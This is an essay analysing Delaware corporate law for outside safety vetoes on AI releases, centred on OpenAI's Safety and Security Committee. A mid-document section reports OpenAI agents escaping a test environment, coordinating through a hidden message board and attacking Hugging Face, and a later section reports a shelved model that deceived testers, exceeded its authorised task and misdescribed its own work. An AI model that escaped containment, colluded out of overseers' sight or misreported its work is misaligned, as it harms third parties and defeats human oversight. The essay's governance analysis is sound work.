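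In the earlier example of a release worth $2 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the profit instead of weighing it against the danger to hospitals. They could still count the model's benefits to its users, because those are part of the mission. They might also argue that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission at all. That is not quite the same as caring about stockholders' returns, but a court might struggle to tell which motive a director had.

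The California Attorney General and OpenAI described the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", but it fits that section a little awkwardly. Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers and duties to someone else, while this clause leaves the decision with the board and limits the reasons it may consider.

A stockholder could challenge the clause under Section 365(a), because OpenAI's charter requires the board to ignore one of the three interests that the section requires it to balance. Section 365(a) has no exception for charters that provide otherwise, though the legislature evidently knew how to write one, since Section 365(c) includes such an exception on a different point.

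OpenAI could reply that its directors still balance all three interests when they set prices, hire staff or raise money, so a special rule for safety could be part of the overall balance. And if Section 141(a) lets a charter hand the duty to balance to somebody else, a charter can presumably also narrow that duty and leave it with the board. Delaware's attorney general negotiated the clause, which suggests that she thinks it is lawful, although her view would not bind a court. The clause would probably survive a challenge, but no Delaware court appears to have ruled on one like it.

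Losing the clause would do limited damage. The directors would go back to balancing three interests, and Section 365(b) would still protect them if they put safety first, but they would no longer have to. The clause seems to be in the same article of the charter as the mission, so the company cannot remove it without the Foundation's approval.

### An "effective approval right"

The veto comes from a contract. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that the company and the Foundation would sign an agreement giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide when a model is safe enough.

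Before the restructuring, a resolution of the nonprofit's board was enough to give the committee its authority, because that board ran everything. Now that the company has its own board, a nonprofit resolution cannot bind it, so the committee's authority over the company has to come from the contract.

This is close to the third and safest version of the invented panel's contract, in which the company makes its promise to a stockholder and names another body to give consent. The Foundation is plainly a stockholder, and a committee should count as a body under Section 122(18). The Foundation also gave up its broader control in return for the promise. The old cases about directors who promise away their judgment should not invalidate a contract like this one.

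Suppose the SSC refuses a model over the same worry about hospital networks, and the company's directors want to release it. The contract bars the release. The directors might cite QVC to argue that their duties override the contract, but the mission-only clause prevents them from citing lost sales or an angry investor. They would have to argue, against the committee whose job is to judge such dangers, that humanity needs the model now, perhaps because other hospitals could use it to defend themselves.

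The contract's requirements are less clear because OpenAI has not published it. "Effective" may mean only that the right works in practice, without a formal vote. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the fullest description of that practice appears to be in a private board resolution from September 2024. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to proceed with a model or may proceed unless the committee orders a halt, which determines whether the model is blocked if the committee does nothing.

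It is also uncertain which decisions the SSC covers. Launching a flagship model surely relates to safety and security, but according to Not For Private Gain (2026), it is unclear whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon or was supposed to.

The SSC's members have a clear advantage over the invented panel, where a virologist might be sued for putting hospitals ahead of stockholders. SSC members are directors of a charity and owe their loyalty to its mission and to the public, so a member who blocks a profitable model because it endangers hospitals is fulfilling a duty under charity law.

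The attorneys general supervise that job, and OpenAI has to keep them informed. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, and give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the Class N rights. The requirement for the contract is weaker, since OpenAI only has to send it and any material amendments to California promptly. Advance notice gives a state time to object but no right of approval.

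### Nine people on two boards

When Not For Private Gain published its update in early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors. Nine of them also sat on the company's board, including Altman, the company's chief executive. The tenth was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they see about safety and security. Anthropic's trustees have to ask for much of that information.

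OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, argued that the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors was worth much less when the boards were almost identical. Todor Markov, another former employee, was more hopeful, because the nonprofit's directors have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

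Hedley's objection is strong against the Class N powers. To replace the company's board over a dangerous release, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to remove themselves from it. The objection is weaker against the SSC, which is smaller and has a chair from outside the company's board. But OpenAI promised to keep only the chair off that board. Inside Philanthropy reports that the committee also includes a former government official, evidently the retired general Paul Nakasone, who is a director of both organisations. If the committee blocked a model, both roles would require him to consider only the mission, but he might already have heard the company's managers tell its board why they needed the launch.

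California requires directors with two roles to take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

OpenAI had also promised that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, a second Foundation director would not sit on the company's board. For most of that year it seemed to be moving away from that goal. In July the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both its own board and the company's. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are OpenAI customers.

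In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. At the company he is only a non-voting observer. His appointment meets the promise as the Delaware Department of Justice worded it, that at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, would not serve on the company's board. California's wording is more specific and calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant in office in October 2025, Christiano does not count. That reading would be pedantic, and someone who has never sat on the company's board is arguably more independent than a director who has just left it.

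Christiano knows OpenAI well, having led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, but he acts independently of it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that in November he criticised AI companies' work on algorithms and thought they should "stop that right now".

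The Foundation also has a financial tie to the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Any gains would go to the charity, not to the SSC's members. Still, Fried and Reiter excluded Hershey and Novo Nordisk from their study because the charities behind them also want profits, and the Foundation is now partly in that position.

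### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the court there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

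This is more evidence than anyone has shown for Anthropic's trust, and it counts against the prediction that guardians never say no. But it is limited, because Kolter did not publicly identify the models or the reasons, and the requests may date from before the contract existed. A committee that could only advise might also request a delay and get one. Since the company agreed each time, the requests did not test whether the committee could have insisted.

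Managers may not have pushed back because they knew the committee could stop them, in which case the veto works even if nobody mentions it. Or the committee may have asked only for short delays that managers did not mind.

### Seven hundred agents and no release

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from OpenAI's reports and the press. Since 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.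 About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

None of these models was on sale, so a veto over releases, like the one the invented panel holds, would not have applied. The SSC has a wider remit that covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so the decision to restart the tests on 7 July may well have needed its approval. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the company asked for that approval, or whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation, which is a sensible role but one that starts after the damage has happened.

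Not For Private Gain called the incident avoidable and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause. The question is fair, but noncompliance would be difficult to prove. If engineers underestimated a danger, their mistake does not show that the directors were thinking about profits, and it may not even show that the directors knew about it.

The committee faced another decision soon afterwards. OpenAI had concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the critical level defined in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level but had not done so, and Not For Private Gain accused it of improvising its safeguards. In its favour, OpenAI had paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules, and it promised in August to revise the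 framework.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The SSC makes the final decision on such releases, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee allowed Astra's release six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It may have had good reasons, but it has not published them. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

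### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October launch. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had fallen short on staying within its authorised task and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

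On the public evidence, managers stopped this model themselves. Jain, who works for the company and not the Foundation, presented the decision as the company applying its own standards. Christiano had joined the SSC less than three weeks earlier, but that doesn't establish that the committee caused the cancellation. It may have asked for it, made clear that it would refuse approval, or simply heard the news. The cancellation is good for safety, but it doesn't show whether the SSC could have stopped the model if managers had wanted to go ahead.

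### Part-time directors

To use a veto well, the SSC has to understand what it is reviewing, but its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may have been speaking loosely about who does the technical work, but it is still an odd way to describe a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

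OpenAI promised the California Attorney General that it would give the nonprofit the staff, services and model access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit can therefore insist that the company pay for a second round of tests, whereas the invented panel could only hope that it would. Weak legal rights do not explain the shortage. If the SSC has too few people, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit's directors, most of whom also direct the company, have not asked for more.

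Christiano's appointment answered one of the group's complaints within days, but its complaints about secrecy are harder to resolve that way. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and it had not published the first by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to explain when the SSC had delayed a model, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and what the contract covers.

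### After the Musk trial, before a public offering

Musk had sued to block the restructuring. According to Obsolete, the judge indicated before the trial that she could have stopped it if he had the right to sue. The case ended in a verdict in May 2026, and the new structure stayed in place. Much of what the public knows about the SSC comes from Kolter's and Taylor's sworn testimony at the trial. But the dispute was over whether OpenAI could change its structure, so the case did not decide whether the approval right binds the company against its board's wishes, which decisions that right covers, or whether a charter can require directors to ignore stockholders' returns.

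Those questions will matter more if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its chief financial officer has told employees it will do in 2027 or sooner. Nothing in the memorandum ends the nonprofit's rights if that happens. The Foundation keeps its Class N powers for as long as it holds the stock, and only its board can decide to give the stock up. The contract would also continue to bind the company, unless its private terms end it or the two sides agree to change it.

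Before OpenAI sells new shares, banks and large investors could ask it to narrow the SSC's approval right. Mostly the same people would consider that request for the company and for the nonprofit, and they might agree to it. They would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The new shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage ownership, which would make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors.

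Public investors might be more eager than the present ones to challenge the mission-only clause. But they would have bought their shares knowing about it, and if they waited nine years to sue, as the stockholder in Moelis did, a court could reject their claim. OpenAI would have to disclose the arrangement clearly to use that defence. It would probably also have to file the SSC's contract, as Anthropic filed its trust agreement.

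## Who can enforce an outside veto, and who can undo it?

If OpenAI's managers released a model that the SSC had refused, the Foundation would be the obvious plaintiff, but it might be reluctant to sue because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The invented panel's members would be eager to sue, but they may have no right to, depending on where the company wrote its promise. A company that expects to lose in court may also be able to remove the veto before anybody sues.

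### Who can go to court

If the company signed a contract with the panellists' nonprofit, the nonprofit can sue for breach as any supplier could. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, the company faces the usual contract remedies if it fails to perform a contract made under Section 122(18). But in the safest version of the panel's contract, the company makes its promise to an investment fund, which might welcome a release the panel has vetoed. That contract should therefore give the nonprofit its own right to enforce the veto and require the nonprofit's consent to any change. The fund may want a better price in return, since it could no longer trade the veto away.

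A charter binds the company to its stockholders, and any of them can ask a court to enforce it. If the safety clause limits what the company may do, a release over the panel's objection is arguably beyond the company's powers. Section 124 lists who can object. A stockholder can ask a court to stop the release. The company, or stockholders acting for it, can sue the responsible directors for any loss. The state's attorney general can seek an order against the unauthorised business. A panel without shares is not on the list, so the right to sue would be reason enough to give it a safety share.

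The claim against the directors is worth little if the release makes money, because the company then has no loss to recover. Under Section 124, an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. Customers who had bought access to a blocked model could keep using it until a court ordered otherwise.

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balanced the three interests only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders would need the full 2%. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly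 $1.4 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $28 billion. The threshold in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only lawsuits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, but it now covers every lawsuit over balancing.

A stockholder should need only one share to sue over the release of a model the charter forbade, because the court would not have to review anybody's balancing. Section 367 may even protect the veto, because an investor who argues that the panel has taken over the board's balancing would have to meet the section's ownership threshold before a court would hear the claim.

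The hospitals that the veto is supposed to protect have no claim, because they are not parties to the charter or the contract and a PBC's directors owe them no duty. The company could give them a right to enforce the contract, but few boards would agree to that, because any hospital in the country might then sue over any release.

An attorney general can do much more when a charity is involved, which is how two states obtained their terms from OpenAI. If the panellists' nonprofit were a charity, the attorney general could make the panellists follow its purpose, but would gain no general right to supervise the AI company. Against an ordinary company, apart from using Section 124, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers under Section 284, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. That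 would abolish the company, a penalty far out of proportion to one release. If the veto is only in a contract, breaking it would probably not give the attorney general a case.

### When it pays to break the promise

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, money that puts the other party where it would have been if the promise had been kept. The panel loses no money when the company releases a blocked model, so it might win only a token amount. To avoid this, the two sides can set the amount of damages in the contract.

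Suppose they agree on damages of $500 million, and the blocked release is worth $2 billion to the company after every other expected cost. The company would be $1.5 billion better off releasing the model and paying the damages than obeying the veto. If its lawyers think it has a 20% chance of winning the case, the expected damages fall to $400 million, and the gain from breaking the promise rises to $1.6 billion. At those odds, the agreed damages would have to exceed $2.5 billion for obeying to be the more profitable choice.

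The company cannot simply agree to a larger payment. Courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, and refuse if it is a penalty meant to frighten the other side into performing. A payment of $2.5 billion to a nonprofit that has lost nothing looks like a penalty. It also looks so large that no board would choose to pay it, which under Grimes could amount to giving up the decision. So any sum a court would enforce is likely too small to stop the release.

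Agreed damages could also tempt the panel to take the money instead of enforcing its veto. Half a billion dollars would fund its work for decades, and the panellists might persuade themselves that this would do more good than delaying one model.

The panel would do better with an injunction, a court order that forbids the release. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fines until it complies. But the panel would need the order within days, long before a full trial, so it would have to ask for a preliminary injunction. To get one, it would have to show that it will probably win at trial, that the release would cause harm that money cannot repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm from delaying the release.

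Ben & Jerry's failed at this stage because it could not show irreparable harm, even though its contract with Unilever provided for an injunction. If a forbidden release led to an attack on hospital networks, the harm would be harder to undo than the sale of an ice-cream business, but the hospitals would suffer it, not the panel. The contract should therefore state that a forbidden release irreparably harms the nonprofit's purpose. Delaware judges often accept such clauses, though they do not have to.

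Courts also usually require whoever wins a preliminary injunction to put up security, in case the order turns out to be a mistake. Security for the delay of a $2 billion release could bankrupt a small nonprofit. The contract can set a token amount, and the company can put money into a trust in advance to pay the nonprofit's legal costs, including those of suing the company, much as Facebook did for its Oversight Board's running costs.

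*Specific performance* is a court order requiring a party to do what it promised. It would help if the company withheld test results or stopped paying the panel, because a judge can specify exactly what the company must hand over. It would help less after a release, because although a court could order the company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the company promised fourteen days' written notice before any release over the panel's objection, the panel would have time to reach a judge. But when the panel is wrong, the notice period would delay an urgently needed model by two weeks.

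### If the contract has a fiduciary out

A fiduciary out would make the veto easier to defend under the older cases, but it could leave the panel with nothing to enforce. If the directors properly decide that their duties require the release, the company has not broken its promise, so it owes no damages and a court has no reason to block the release.

The panel could still challenge that decision. If the clause resembled the one in the Goosehead settlement, the court would decide whether the board's conclusion was reasonable, not whether the model was dangerous. Directors who could point to an attack already under way and to hospitals asking for the new model might win even if the panel was right about the risk. The panel would also have to show, within days, that it would probably win.

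Careful drafting can limit the damage. The contract could require the independent directors to be unanimous, as at BRP, and to give written reasons and two weeks' notice. It could also list the permitted emergencies, such as approaching bankruptcy. But directors' duties extend beyond the listed emergencies, and a challenger could use QVC and Omnicare to argue that the exception was too narrow. The company has to choose how much of this legal risk to accept in exchange for a firmer promise.

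### Suing over the veto, or suing the panel

Stockholders who object to the veto can ask a court to strike it down. *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises people challenging a company's bylaws to sue within three years, because of the time bar applied in Moelis. An AI company that clearly disclosed its veto might therefore expect to be safe from such suits after three years.

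The veto would be safe only from the claim that it is invalid in every case. Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro (2026) point out in *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* that the Delaware Supreme Court left room for later claims "based on specific circumstances that may arise in the future". Each important refusal by the panel could therefore produce a new lawsuit. For example, a stockholder could wait until the panel blocked a model in year six and then argue that directors would breach their duties by obeying that refusal.

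Investors might also sue the panellists themselves, arguing that the veto makes them controllers who owe duties to the other stockholders. Delaware made this argument much harder in 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Under the new Section 144, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a person is a controlling stockholder only if that person:

- owns or controls most of the votes in the general election of directors, or in the election of directors who hold most of the board's votes;
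- has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to choose a majority of the board;
- or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder.

The panel does not meet any of these tests. Its share carries no vote in board elections, and its right to refuse releases does not let it choose directors. An investor could reply that the definition applies only "for purposes of this section", which mainly concerns deals in which directors or controllers have a personal interest. The investor could also rely on Section 141(a), which attaches duties to any board power the charter transfers, whether or not the panel controls the company.

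Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both appear to be controllers under the statute's wording, because each can choose most or all of a company's directors. A Delaware General Assembly draft of SB 21 dated 3 March 2025 shows that, during revision, the drafters added the test about choosing a majority of the board. An outside body that takes the power to appoint directors may therefore take on duties that a body with only a veto avoids.

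Section 144 protects controllers from paying damages if they breach those duties through carelessness. They remain liable for disloyalty, bad faith, knowingly breaking the law and improper personal gain. A trust that carelessly chose a weak director would not have to pay damages, but one that demanded money for an affiliated charity before allowing a launch might.

Section 145 lets a company indemnify its directors, officers, employees and agents, meaning that it repays what a lawsuit costs them. Panellists who want this protection may not want to call themselves agents, because Section 122(5) subjects an agent's authority to Section 141(a). But Section 145 also covers people who serve another organisation at the company's request, so the company could formally ask the panellists to serve as directors of their nonprofit.

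The protection applies only if a panellist acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was "in or not opposed to" the company's best interests. Somebody who blocked a profitable release to protect hospitals could have trouble meeting this test, so the charter should state that the company regards safety objections as serving its interests. If stockholders sue her on the company's behalf, the company may pay her legal expenses but not a judgment against her. If she loses, it needs a court's permission to pay even the expenses.

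The company may insure people against liabilities it could not itself indemnify, so insurance can fill part of the gap. The statute permits but does not require most payments to people who are not directors or officers, so the panellists should insist on a contract that requires the company to make them.

### Closing the exits

A company that no longer wants an outside veto can get out of it lawfully. The table lists the ways to do so, what each one requires if the documents don't address it, and the drawbacks of blocking it.

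| Way out | What the company needs | Clause that closes it | Cost of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the charter | Board approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock | Consent of the panel's class of stock, or a much larger majority | Mistakes in the veto are harder to correct |
| Merge with another company | Board approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock | Panel's consent to any merger that weakens the veto | Buyers offer less or stay away |
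| Move the model to a subsidiary | Board approval | Veto covers every company in the group | Joint ventures become harder to negotiate |
| Sell the model | Board approval, plus a stockholder vote if it makes up substantially all the assets | Buyer must accept the veto | A lower price |
| Replace the panellists | Depends on who appoints them | Members choose their successors, and the company may not hire them for two years after they leave | A poor panel is hard to remove, and fewer people will serve |
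| Give up PBC status | Board approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock | Panel's consent | The company cannot easily become conventional to attract investors |
| Move to Nevada or Texas | Board approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock | Panel's consent, and the new charter must repeat the veto | The company cannot easily leave if Delaware law gets worse |

The choice between a class vote and a larger majority matters for charter amendments. Under the Delaware Code's Section 242, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, if a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that larger vote can remove the requirement. So if changing the veto takes 85% of the stock, a bare majority cannot delete the 85% rule and then the veto.

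But the 85% requirement can also block good amendments. If small models, which the sample clause leaves out, became the main danger, the board, the panel and most stockholders might all want to change the definition and still fall short of 85% because many investors never vote. A class vote is more flexible because the panel can consent to a sensible change, which then needs only an ordinary majority of the rest of the stock.

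A merger can remove a special right without the class vote that a charter amendment would need, because Delaware courts read the rules on mergers and amendments separately. Under Section 251 of the Delaware Code (2024), stockholders approve a merger by a majority of the outstanding stock, and the surviving company can have a different charter. Drafters address this by protecting the right against any change, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

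Selling the model is even easier. Section 271 requires a stockholder vote only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, and not when it transfers them to a wholly owned subsidiary. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a case in which a subsidiary that made up 68% of a company's assets, and most of its profitable business, counted as substantially all. A former Delaware chief justice called part of the test "more than a tad unclear". One unreleased model at a company with several successful products would probably not count, so the directors could sell it without a stockholder vote.

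A veto may also not cover transfers of a company's assets to its lenders. Stream TV, a developer of 3D screens, had a charter that required a class vote before it disposed of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. When the company ran out of money, it agreed to transfer its assets to secured creditors without that vote. In 2022, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the vote was necessary. The legislature then changed the law. Under Section 272, a stockholder consent right in a charter provision that takes effect in or after August 2023 does not cover certain transfers of pledged property unless the charter expressly extends it to them.

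AI developers borrow heavily to pay for chips and data centres. If the invented company pledged a blocked model as security for a loan and then defaulted, the lender might take the model without being bound by the panel's veto. The charter could forbid the company from pledging covered models unless the lender accepts the veto, but lenders would charge more for a loan on those terms.

A PBC used to need a two-thirds vote to give up its status. Delaware removed that requirement in 2020, so the ordinary majority for charter amendments now applies. A veto written into the charter would survive the change. But the directors would lose the protection of Section 365(b), and a board that had openly accepted losses for the hospitals' sake would then have to explain how the veto helped stockholders.

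A company that moves to another state by converting under Section 266 of the Delaware Code remains the same legal person and keeps its debts and duties, so its contract with the panel should survive. But the plan of conversion can include a new charter, and a veto in the old charter disappears if the new one omits it. If the company was incorporated before August 2022, charter restrictions on mergers also apply to conversions unless the charter says otherwise. Charters of companies incorporated later must mention conversions specifically to restrict them.

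SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas now lets a listed company block lawsuits on its behalf by stockholders who own less than 3% of its shares, so a similar move by an AI company could leave fewer people able to enforce a veto. Rappaport and colleagues note that some critics blamed Laster's 2024 Moelis ruling for encouraging companies to leave Delaware. A panel with the right to refuse such a move would usually be deciding a question that has little to do with AI safety.

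The main difficulty with blocking every way around the veto is that the company would need the five experts' consent for mergers, loans, subsidiaries and its state of incorporation, when it set out to give them a say only over model releases. Stockholders can agree to all of that in a charter, though investors will pay less for the shares. In a contract outside Section 122(18), the longer list makes the arrangement look more like Ken Moelis's eighteen approval rights, and therefore makes it easier for a court to strike down.

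### A veto that comes from the law

A veto imposed by statute avoids most of these problems. For example, a Delaware drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. This requirement does not take management away from the board, because directors have power to run a company only within the law. The stockholders cannot vote the requirement away, and the company cannot escape it by reincorporating in Texas.

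Directors may sometimes treat contract damages as a price worth paying, but Delaware law doesn't let them treat a fine that way. If a statute set a $500 million fine for releasing a blocked model, the directors could make the same calculation and find that the company would still be $1.5 billion ahead. The duty of loyalty would still prohibit the release, because it forbids directors to break the law for profit, even if the stockholders would gain.

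A statute would also bind competitors, so a careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a reckless one. But legislators can repeal it, and officials can use their power over releases for political ends. An agency may also know less about a new model than the company's own panel. A private veto can be faster to adopt and easier to fit to one company's products. U.S. Steel's golden share combines the two approaches, since the company's charter contains the veto and a federal national-security agreement backs it.

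The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In June, Fortune (2026) described President Trump's newly signed order on reviewing the most advanced models as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

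*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The signatories accepted that writing these measures into law may eventually make sense.

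In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

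Even if every company keeps these promises, the accord does not create an outside veto. The auditor assesses the controls and reports to a committee of directors, who decide what to do. Section 141(a) easily allows this because the auditor only gives advice. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. A company that falsely told investors or customers it had hired an auditor could face a claim for deceiving them, but the claim would not stop a release.

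Basu reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". A signatory incorporated in Delaware could go further without waiting for Congress. Its stockholders could use Section 102(d) to approve a charter clause that forbids the release of any model until the auditor has certified the controls on it. The auditor would then hold something close to the invented panel's veto, and would need the same protection from lawsuits and from being replaced by the company after an unwelcome report.
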